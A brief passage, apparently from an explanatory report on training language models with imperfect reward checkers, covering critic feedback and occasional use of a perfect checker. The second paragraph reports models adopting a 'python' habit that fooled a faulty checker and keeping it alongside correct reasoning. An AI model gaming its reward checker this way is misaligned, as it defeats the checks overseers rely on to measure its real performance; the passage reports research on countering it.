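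A checker's blind spots matter less when it only gives advice and something else decides the reward. Wu and Raghunathan also trained Qwen inside the loop with its own feedback, which it had not been trained to give. The answer key still determined the reward, so following bad advice to a wrong answer earned none. First-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, nearly as much as with the trained critic (31.2%).

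Occasional use of a perfect checker can help when an unreliable one must supply most of the rewards. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker once every ten training steps largely restored the progress of models that had stopped improving too early. They had to use it every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python". Even then, the models usually kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.
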